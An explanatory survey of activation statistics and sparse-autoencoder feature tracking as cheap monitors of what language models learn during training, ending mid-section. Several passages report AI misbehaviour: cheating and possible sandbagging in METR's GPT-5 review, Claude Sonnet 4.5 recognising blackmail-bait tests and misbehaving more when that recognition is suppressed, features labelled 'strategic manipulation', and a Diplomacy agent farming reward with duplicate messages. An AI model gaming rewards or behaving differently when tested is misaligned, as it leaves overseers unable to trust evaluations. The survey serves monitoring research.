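# Activation statistics as monitors of what a model is learning during training

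## What activation statistics are and what they would replace

An activation statistic is a number, or a small group of numbers, that summarises what a neural network computes internally while it processes a fixed set of inputs. Some researchers calculate these statistics repeatedly during training, hoping to learn what the model can do, or how it is likely to behave, without running a full set of tests. The statistics take little compute, while behavioural tests have become slow, expensive and, for the strongest models, hard to build. It is much less clear whether the statistics contain the information researchers want.

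### Training, checkpoints and activations

A large language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training begins with random weights. At each training step, software runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over a very large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. A training run is one complete training of one model.

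During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Outside researchers depend on the few model families whose developers publish checkpoints. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models.

The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token's vector (a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands long) into a new one. These intermediate numbers are the activations. They depend on the input as well as on the weights, which change only at training steps. An activation statistic therefore describes a model together with a particular set of inputs, and changing the inputs can change the statistic even if the model stays the same.

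The individual units that produce activations, the neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Many researchers look instead for features: directions in the space of activations that tend to respond to one recognisable property of the input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

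$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

The vector $f$ has one entry per feature, often many thousands, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Researchers train the network so that the reconstruction $\hat h$ is close to $h$ while nearly all entries of $f$ are zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is that feature's strength on the current input. A person later gives the feature a label, such as "French text", after looking through the inputs on which it is active. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. The checkpoints share one dictionary, so a researcher can follow the same feature from one checkpoint to the next.

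### The trouble with testing behaviour

The obvious way to find out what a checkpoint can do is a behavioural evaluation, which gives it tasks and scores its answers. This is slow during a training run because the model has to generate its answers token by token, often several per question. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, point out that a team can rebalance the training data when one ability lags, but only if the scores arrive in time, and a full evaluation can take tens of hours. Testing on a small sample of questions is quicker, but they warn that it biases the estimate. They instead use a small network to predict the scores from activations, which cut the wait from about an hour to about three minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters.

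Training already computes the loss, so monitoring it takes no extra computation. But loss averages over every kind of text, and Liu and colleagues note that it tends to level off while scores on particular tasks go on changing. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that loss fell almost steadily during the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models, while the effective number of dimensions used by the activations fell, rose and fell again. This number could hold information that the loss does not, or it could track something of no practical interest. Because it both falls and rises, it takes the same value at quite different points in a run, so a single reading cannot show how far training has progressed.

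Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it half the time. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By March the best model was solving nearly all of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Intervals that wide make it hard to tell one generation of models from the next, and harder still to tell apart two checkpoints from the same training run.

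Harder tasks are the natural answer, but they are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task, just to measure how long it takes a human, would use more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars.

METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", partly because programs can't grade some of the work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes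 two exercises of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Expert readers can evaluate a finished model, but it is impractical to convene them every thousand training steps.

The difficulty of measuring behaviour is a good reason to want activation statistics, but where behaviour is hard to measure, it is equally hard to tell whether a statistic works. An effective rank of 40, for example, means nothing until someone compares it with measured behaviour to find out what it corresponds to.

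A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR looked into this before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped to establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also found many cases of cheating. Activation statistics avoid only part of this problem. They need no answer that a model could hold back, but a researcher still has to feed the model some inputs. If the wording of those inputs marks them as a test, the activations may differ from those on ordinary inputs, just as the answers would.

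### Measures of spread

The most common activation statistics measure how many dimensions a model's activations occupy. A researcher runs $M$ inputs through the model and keeps one activation vector of length $d$ for each. Li and colleagues keep the last token's vector at the last layer, because it depends on all the preceding text and directly determines the next-token prediction. The vectors form the rows of an $M\times d$ matrix. If we treat each vector as a point, the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure how far the cloud of points extends along perpendicular directions. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large singular value and several small ones, while a ball-shaped cloud has equal singular values.

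Effective rank turns the list into one number. Divide each singular value by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting shares, and take the exponential:

$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

If a matrix has two singular values, 3 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy is $0.75\times0.288+0.25\times1.386\approx0.562$, so the effective rank is $e^{0.562}\approx1.75$. With two equal singular values, the shares are both 0.5, the entropy is $\ln 2$, and the effective rank is exactly 2. The first matrix has a lower effective rank because its cloud of points spreads more along one direction than the other.

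Researchers call this measure RankMe when they apply it to activations, but they don't all compute it from the same numbers. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, uses singular values, as above. Li and colleagues use the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values if the researcher first subtracts the average vector. Squaring gives large values more weight, so in the example the shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank drops to about 1.38.

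The participation ratio answers the same question without logarithms:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

It too equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it leans still harder towards the largest ones. On a two-dimensional example the differences look like a quibble. They stop looking like one when a single strong direction sits on top of a long tail of weak ones:

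| Measure | Singular values 3 and 1 | Two equal values | One value of 10 and 99 values of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from singular values | 1.75 | 2 | 88 |
| Effective rank, from covariance eigenvalues | 1.38 | 2 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 2 | 3.9 |

The measures in the last column give 88, 20 or 4 dimensions for the same set of activations. Comparing the "effective rank" in two papers is therefore risky without checking that they use the same formula.

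Alpha-ReQ measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall off in the tail. In large language models, they fall roughly as a power of their position in the list, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, so plotting $\ln\lambda_i$ against $\ln i$ gives roughly a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ the hundredth eigenvalue is a hundredth of the first, and with $\alpha=2$ it is a ten-thousandth. A larger $\alpha$ therefore goes with a lower effective rank. Li and colleagues report both $\alpha$ and effective rank, and note that $\alpha$ does not depend on the vector length $d$, which helps when comparing models of different widths.

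The number of inputs also limits the effective rank. A matrix with $M$ rows has at most $M$ nonzero singular values, so its effective rank cannot exceed $M$. Li and colleagues ran 15,000 text sequences through each checkpoint. Billa used 200 examples per task in small purpose-built models, but some of the task sets for Pythia were much smaller. The smallest, which tested learning from examples in the prompt, had 16 prompts. With one vector per prompt, its effective rank could not exceed 16, whatever the model had learned.

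None of these measures shows what the activations represent. Rotating every activation vector in the same way would change what each direction stands for without changing the singular values. Two models could therefore have exactly the same effective rank even if they had learned quite different skills, or if one were helpful and the other malicious.

### Counts and directions

Other statistics stay closer to particular neurons or features. The simplest is the share that is active on a task:

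$$A=\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[a_j(x)>\tau\big].$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron or feature $j$ on input $x$, $n$ is the number of neurons or features, $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher picks, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. One could also measure the share active on at least one input, which can be very different from the average share active per input. If each of 100 inputs activates a different 1% of the features, the average share active on each input is 1%, while the share active at least once is 100%.

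Counts of features born and lost compare two checkpoints. A crosscoder assigns each feature $i$ a separate direction vector $d_i^{(t)}$ at every checkpoint $t$, and the length of that vector is close to zero where the checkpoint makes no use of the feature. The number born between checkpoints $s$ and $t$ is then

$$B(s,t)=\#\big\{i:\ \lVert d_i^{(s)}\rVert<\tau\le\lVert d_i^{(t)}\rVert\big\},$$

and swapping $s$ and $t$ gives the number lost. Researchers without a crosscoder can train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, pair up the features that look most alike, and count the leftovers as births and losses. This is shakier. Two autoencoders can find somewhat different dictionaries even in the same activations, so some of the apparent births may have nothing to do with the model.

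Mean movement along a chosen direction is the statistic that bears most directly on alignment. The researcher picks a direction $v$ of length 1, for instance the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless answers, and measures how far the activations $h_t(x)$ at checkpoint $t$ have shifted along it since the start of fine-tuning:

$$m_t=\frac1M\sum_x v\cdot\big(h_t(x)-h_0(x)\big).$$

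This number can be interpreted in terms of whatever $v$ represents, provided $v$ still represents the same thing at checkpoint $t$. Further training may change that. The number is also an average, so it is zero if half the inputs move one way and the other half move the opposite way by the same amount.

### Activations, weights and gradients

Researchers apply several of the same formulas to weights, which can cause confusion. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-type models and computed the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix, the we ​ights that convert the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This computation needs no inputs. They also computed the effective rank of the last-layer activations and found little correlation between the two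 ranks across models. Changing the batch size, the amount of text processed per training step, changed the rank of the weights considerably but the rank of the activations hardly at all. Evidence about a statistic computed on weights therefore can't replace evidence about the same statistic computed on activations, or vice versa.

Other measures use gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. Billa timed five measures on a tiny model of 405,000 parameters. RankMe took about one second per checkpoint. Estimating the local learning coefficient, which measures how complicated the loss surface is around the current weights, took 11 seconds, and computing the effective rank of the gradients for individual examples took 85. Activations need only a forward pass, the ordinary computation by which a model processes text, so low compute is a stronger argument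 for activation statistics than for the other measures.

### Three jobs and what each demands

People want to use activation statistics to determine what a model can do now, to detect a change before it appears in behaviour, or to choose the best of several models. A statistic can work well for one of these purposes and be useless for the others.

For reading the present state, the basic requirement is predictive validity. The statistic has to forecast the behavioural score on cases that played no part in building it. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, and for a bad reason. Over a training run loss falls, most abilities improve, and nearly any internal quantity drifts in some direction. Anything that drifts will correlate with anything else that drifts, including the step counter. The more telling quantity is incremental validity: what the statistic adds to a prediction that already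 uses loss and training step. One way to express it is

$$\Delta R^2=R^2(\text{loss, step, statistic})-R^2(\text{loss, step}),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for. A cheap behavioural test belongs among the rivals too. Billa records, for every checkpoint, the probability that the model gives to the correct answers. This needs no written answers from the model, and it can reveal gradual progress that a count of right and wrong answers would miss.

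The comparison has to use whole held-out training runs. Neighbouring checkpoints of a run are very similar, so the 154 checkpoints of one Pythia model are close to a single example. Fitting a predictor on half of them and testing it on the other half therefore gives little evidence of how well it would work on another model.

The behavioural measure also needs checking. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and scored the new estimates by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and predicting the rest. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. An activation statistic that failed to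 track the first rise might still describe the model accurately, with the mismatch due only to the time-horizon scale.

To give advance warning, a signal has to appear before the behaviour changes. The number of training steps between the two is the lead time, and measuring it requires a rule for when the change happened. Billa dates the emergence of an ability to the first step at which accuracy passes 10% and stays above it for at least five checkpoints in a row. Raising the threshold to 50% moved the date by less than 15% on hard tasks. The smallest model learned one level of multiplication at around step 44,500, where a 15% shift would be nearly 6,700 steps, so a claimed lead of a few thousand steps could depend on the choice of threshold.

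Billa calls a measure a precursor if its changes correlate most strongly with later changes in behaviour, with an absolute correlation above 0.3. This is a reasonable way to study the order of events, but it doesn't provide an alarm, because the calculation uses the whole run, including everything after the ability appeared. Someone monitoring a run in progress has only past data and needs a rule, set beforehand, for when to act.

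Such a rule makes two kinds of error. Its false negative rate is the share of real changes that it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of cases without a real change in which it raises an alarm. Suppose that 5 of 100 fine-tuning runs produce a harmful model, and a monitor flags 4 of those 5 along with 10 of the 95 harmless runs. Its false negative rate is 20% and its false positive rate is about 11%, but only 4 of its 14 alarms are correct. The estimates are also uncertain because there are so few harmful runs. Even if the monitor had caught all five, its true false negative rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

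Many papers instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the statistic ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most of the harmful runs if its operators set the threshold too high. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare harmful runs are, and their rarity is why most alarms in the example above were false.

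A statistic used to choose between models must be higher for better models even when the models differ in size, data or training settings. A statistic that tracks one run well may fail at this, because the settings stay the same within a run. Kulkarni and colleagues advise against using geometric measures to choose between models. They recommend comparing such measures only across models with matched training settings, and alongside tests on actual tasks. Choosing models by a statistic also makes it a target, which passive observation does not, and a measure tends to become less useful once people target it (Goodhart's law).

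## Following features through real training runs

Most research on how features develop uses published checkpoints from finished training runs. Researchers run the same text through each checkpoint and look for features that appear, change or vanish. To track these changes, they have to decide when a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at the next.

### Why one dictionary doesn't fit a whole run

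The simplest approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the last checkpoint and apply it to all the earlier ones. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this with Pythia-12B in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They fed 26,074 exam questions to 25 checkpoints and counted how many of the autoencoder's labelled features were active at each. Fewer than 3% were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. Along the way, the share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000.

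These numbers could reflect what the model had learned at each point, or only how closely its activations resembled the final ones. A dictionary fitted at the end contains the directions that the finished model uses. It would miss physics if an earlier checkpoint represented it along a different direction, and it would miss any feature that the model once had and later lost. The autoencoder also kept only the strongest feature for each question, so the count partly measures how many different features the questions were spread over.

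The opposite approach is to train a fresh autoencoder on every checkpoint. Each autoencoder then fits its own checkpoint, but feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the next, and matching features afterwards is unreliable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite overlaps as low as 30% between autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, but argue that better designs largely avoid the problem. For autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active features per input, the best pairing of features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are perpendicular, though that average could still include many poor matches.

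The amount of data used to train an autoencoder also affects which features it finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on activations from 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. It counted a feature as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference feature. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share recovered was 2% with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million, even though the autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference did. A simple count that treated these two autoencoders as coming from different checkpoints would have recorded the other 71% as features appearing or disappearing, although the model was the same.

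### Starting each autoencoder from the last

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, keep the dictionaries aligned across checkpoints with a method called SAE-Track. It trains an ordinary autoencoder on the first checkpoint's activations, then starts each later autoencoder as a copy of the previous one and trains it briefly on the new checkpoint's activations. These later autoencoders can need less than a twentieth of the usual training. Feature 500 counts as the same feature throughout because it keeps its place in the list while its direction changes gradually.

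This works only if activations change slowly. Xu and colleagues prove that they do under idealised conditions. If the gradient never exceeds $G$, and the activations change by at most $L$ times the change in the weights, then one training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves an activation by at most $\eta L G$. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the limit between them 1,000 times as large, so whether the dictionary keeps up with the activations has to be tested. Xu and colleagues found that their autoencoders behaved much like ones trained from scratch.

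In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed later. Of 256 sampled features, some kept their meaning, some switched to a different one, and some began as noise and gradually became coherent, so the same feature index can have different meanings at different points in training.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether features form suddenly. For each feature $i$ they took the 25 inputs that activated it most strongly at the final checkpoint, measured how similar the model's activations on those inputs were at each earlier checkpoint $t$, and subtracted the similarity among random inputs:

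$$M_i(t)=\overline{\mathrm{sim}}_t(\text{top inputs of feature } i)-\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random inputs}).$$

For most concept features this rose smoothly. A gradual rise is useful for monitoring because it leaves time to react. However, choosing the 25 inputs requires the final checkpoint, which doesn't exist during the run. Someone monitoring live would have to choose them another way, perhaps using an earlier model.

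Feature directions also kept drifting after their meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training. A direction chosen early in pretraining to measure movement along a feature is therefore likely to stop matching the feature.

### One dictionary shared by many checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the handover by fitting all the checkpoints together. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using activations from a middle layer. For each token, the crosscoder combines the activations from all 32 checkpoints into one shared list of feature strengths. The crosscoder's training penalises long direction vectors, so a feature's vector shrinks towards zero at checkpoints that don't use the feature. Plotting the vector's length against the model's training step gives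 a history of the feature.

To check that the length of a feature's vector at a checkpoint reflects something in the model, Ge and colleagues trained probes to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the feature was active. The probes' error tended to be smaller when the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

The features fall into two groups. Some exist in the untrained network, dip and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. The others begin to form around step 1,000, and most of them last for most of the run. Feature directions also change sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to what they were before. After that, they rotate slowly enough that the final directions still resemble those just after step 1,000. A dictionary taken from the end of the run would therefore miss much of what happened at the beginning, even for features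 that survived.

Features that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared after step 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the complexity of 100 features. The more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

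Loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when hardly any of these features have formed. To find out what the model was learning instead, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of tokens. The predictions soon matched both, and the loss approached the value expected from predicting with those frequencies alone. They call this the statistical learning phase, and the period after it the feature learning phase. The share of the activation space that the features occupy also shrinks and then grows around the turning point, much as the effective rank does in the first two of Li and colleagues' three phases.

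The crosscoder shows a reorganisation that isn't visible from the falling loss alone. But comparing the model's predictions with token frequencies, a behavioural test that takes little compute, detects the same transition.

The date may also be specific to Pythia. All Pythia models train on the same data in the same order, and their learning rate stops rising at step 1,430. Agreement between two sizes of Pythia is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated runs. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted crosscoders to unembedding weights instead of activations. The weights changed most between steps 512 and 1,600 in Pythia. In OLMo-2-7B the peak came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, and it did not stand out clearly from chance.

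### When a feature starts to matter

Showing that a feature exists does not show that the model uses it. To connect features with performance, Ge and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution to a score $m$, such as how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one:

$$\mathrm{attr}_i=f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's strength, and the product approximates how much the score would fall if the feature were set to zero. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the phrase between noun and verb appeared later, and several of them were the largest contributor at different points in training.

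Ge and colleagues then tested these estimates by intervening. On three simple language tasks, removing a few dozen of the top features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that performance depended on these features. However, they ranked the features by average contribution over all 32 checkpoints, so the experiment did not test whether the features could be picked out before performance improved. The crosscoder has a similar limitation, since its shared feature strengths depend on later checkpoints as well as earlier ones. To use one during training, a team would have to refit it as new checkpoints arrived, and the computation required would grow with the number of checkpoints.

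Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, set out to date the point at which a feature becomes important for a task. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. The task was to choose verbs that agree with their subjects. A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb when the feature is set to zero. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

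$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(1)}|+|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}.$$

If silencing a feature shifts the preference by 0.1 at the first checkpoint and by 0.3 at the second, its RelIE is 0.75. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 would give the same value, so Bayazit and colleagues set a minimum effect size when they plotted the results. Because RelIE uses absolute values, a feature that helped early and did harm later can have the same RelIE as one that helped throughout.

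Pythia's accuracy on the task rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Each training step covers about 2 million tokens, so this period includes the turning point at step 1,000. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". By 4 billion, Pythia had features for compound nouns and for plural nouns that refer to people. Accuracy then levelled off, but new features continued to gain importance. In BLOOM, shared features gradually replaced separate features for individual languages.

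Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and shifts in the activations. The features help explain the jumps, but this design could not have been used to predict them. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions. They also approximated the indirect effects with gradients, which does not strictly guarantee that a feature caused the behaviour.

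He and colleagues examined another problem with comparing when a feature appears in a model's activations and when it appears in its behaviour. A model's answer passes through the unembedding weights, which are still changing early in training. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the last layer's activations classified the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was at chance. In small models trained for the purpose, raising only the learning rate of the unembedding weights closed the gap between probe and output sooner, and final losses stayed within 0.06 of each other. An activation statistic can therefore seem to give early warning because the output layer lags behind, and changing one training setting could remove most of that lead.

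### Matching features by when they fire

Another option is to train the autoencoders independently and pair features by the inputs that activate them. This can match a feature even if its direction rotates, as long as it still responds to the same text.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied this to seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with four layers from each model. They recorded every feature's activation on the same 20,000 tokens. An algorithm then paired the features of neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation between their records, and the researchers kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A chain of these pairs is one feature's history.

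In the smaller model, 51 features persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and 37 of them were already present at step 1,000. In the larger model, 49 features persisted and 29 were present at step 1,000. The selection rule partly explains why so many appeared early, since a feature that first appeared after step 40,000 could not qualify. Stecher and colleagues add that under the strictest rule, which requires a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, every remaining feature was present at step 1,000, but this is true by definition because step 1,000 is one of the six.

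The autoencoders also had little training data, at most about 256,000 activations each, which is a twentieth of the smallest amount that Ghosh and colleagues tried. Matching features by activity is less strict than matching them by direction, so the 2% recovery rate does not apply here. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random seeds, the number of persistent features varied by no more than 12%, but they may not have been the same features.

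To test whether the persistent features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed them all at once and measured the increase in loss. They compared this with removing about the same number of features from two other groups. The first group was also broad, meaning that the tokens each feature responds to include those of many narrower features, but its features did not persist. The second group, the "leaves", were active about as often but had no narrower features beneath them.

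| Features removed | Increase in loss, Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Increase in loss, Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Stecher and colleagues describe the gap between persistent features and leaves in the smaller model as about 91-fold, but the denominator of that ratio is indistinguishable from zero. The difference is 0.91 in the smaller model and only 0.28 in the larger one. Comparing persistent features with other broad features is a better test of persistence, and that difference doesn't shrink in the larger model. It is 0.33 in the smaller model, where the intervals overlap, and 0.38 in the larger one, where they don't.

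In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 persistent features that were hardest to interpret raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32, which have recognisable meanings, raised it by 0.001. The 19 mostly respond to debris such as broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Monitoring only the features with recognisable meanings would therefore have missed nearly everything that mattered for the loss.

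Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist, using six properties such as how broadly a feature is active. The AUROC was 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. These are respectable values, but only 1.2% of the candidates in the smaller model were future persistent features. Only 4 of the predictor's top 37 candidates were right, and it missed the other 33 persistent features. The predictor was also fitted and tested on features from the same model, so the result does not show that it would work on a new training run. Most importantly, it predicts only which features will last, not which capabilities the model will acquire or when.

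### Describing a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards, is a good place to look for unexpected behavior because the model can earn more reward in ways its developers did not intend. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two runs in which a large Qwen3 model learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The runs produced 6,400 game transcripts.

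The features came from a separate model, Gemma 3, rather than from the model being trained. Gemma processed the trained model's transcripts, and an existing autoencoder turned Gemma's activations into features. Neither Gemma nor the autoencoder changed during the run, so the dictionary stayed fixed and feature 500 was the same feature throughout. However, the features describe only the text that the trained model wrote, so they can't reveal anything it represented internally but did not express.

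Yan and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed over training, and had a language model group similar ones into descriptions of behaviour. For example, the trained model increasingly played the part of Napoleon. It also sent more duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned none.

Three developers of the training environment judged, on average, 85% of the grouped descriptions helpful and 83% easy to apply. To test whether the descriptions were useful in practice, Yan and colleagues showed 32 volunteers pairs of short excerpts and asked which came from later in training, with and without a description to help. Accuracy improved for 7 of the 12 grouped descriptions tested, which is close to what one would expect if the descriptions made no difference on average. The best description raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while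 one about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because some of the excerpts contained no foreign language. These individual estimates are rough because the 277 responses were spread over 18 descriptions, including six from a language model that had summarised the transcripts.

One result looks like early warning. One run improved steadily and the other stalled, and their rewards separated at batch 9 of 25. The activations of a feature linked to the tool call that ends a phase of the game had already separated at batch 6. However, one run of each kind gives only one lead time, and any two runs will differ in some feature. The important comparison is with a script that counts how often the model makes that tool call, which would take almost no compute. Yan and colleagues did search the text for duplicate messages and diary entries, and these simple counts closely followed the feature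 counts. They leave comparisons with other monitoring tools to future work.

### Production models

Evidence about the strongest models has to come from their developers. Anthropic's safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news article in Transformer, describes features that became active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The features suggested that the model represented the situation as artificial. Anthropic concluded that this recognition of tests "grew more salient during training". When researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

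This use of checkpoint comparison is more practical than any in the Pythia studies. It gives a reason to trust good behaviour on tests somewhat less, which neither the loss nor the test scores could have given. The effect was limited, since the model with suppressed features was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. It is unclear whether any training or release decision relied on the comparison.

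Other accounts of Anthropic's models describe a single point in training. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This finding does not show when in training the distinction arose. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on one snapshot from post-training, the stage after pretraining. Its features have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". If the same autoencoder were applied to other snapshots, a feature that seems absent may only have moved, as with Pythia-12B.

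### From dating a change to predicting one

Stecher and colleagues found that the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The effective rank of that layer's activations fell from 84 to 28, and later to 13. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data made almost no difference, so the cause was in the model. The loss kept falling during this period, so only internal measurements revealed the change.

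A monitor would probably have raised an alarm during this run. It is hard to say whether the alarm would have been false, because nobody has linked the collapse to a change in what the model could do. Effective rank alone would not have settled the question. It fell even lower, to 6, in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, where the autoencoder still worked and persistent features remained. An alarm set to go off below 20 would have flagged both models.

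The date is also only as precise as the checkpoint spacing, which here leaves a window of 40,000 steps. Closer spacing would narrow the window but would not give a false positive rate. To estimate that rate, researchers need many separate runs, including some in which nothing important changes, and a threshold that they fix before looking at the results. Together, the feature studies cover only a handful of pretraining runs, mostly from the Pythia family. Such a test is more feasible for monitors of emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, because fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat many times.

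## Correlations with capability and why small samples mislead

Some researchers report that an activation statistic rises or falls with capability, which would make it possible to estimate a model's ability from its activations. Most of the evidence consists of correlations across a few models, or across many checkpoints from very few training runs. In data like these, a statistic can easily have a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 with capability and still be useless for estimating the ability of the next model.

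### The Utility Law

Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, start from an analogy with people: someone who solves a problem with less effort is probably more able. Their measure of effort is the Model Utilization Index (MUI), the share of a model's neurons or features that it uses on a set of tasks. For every token of an answer, they score how strongly each neuron pushed the model towards that token, and they keep the top thousandth of neurons in each layer. The index is

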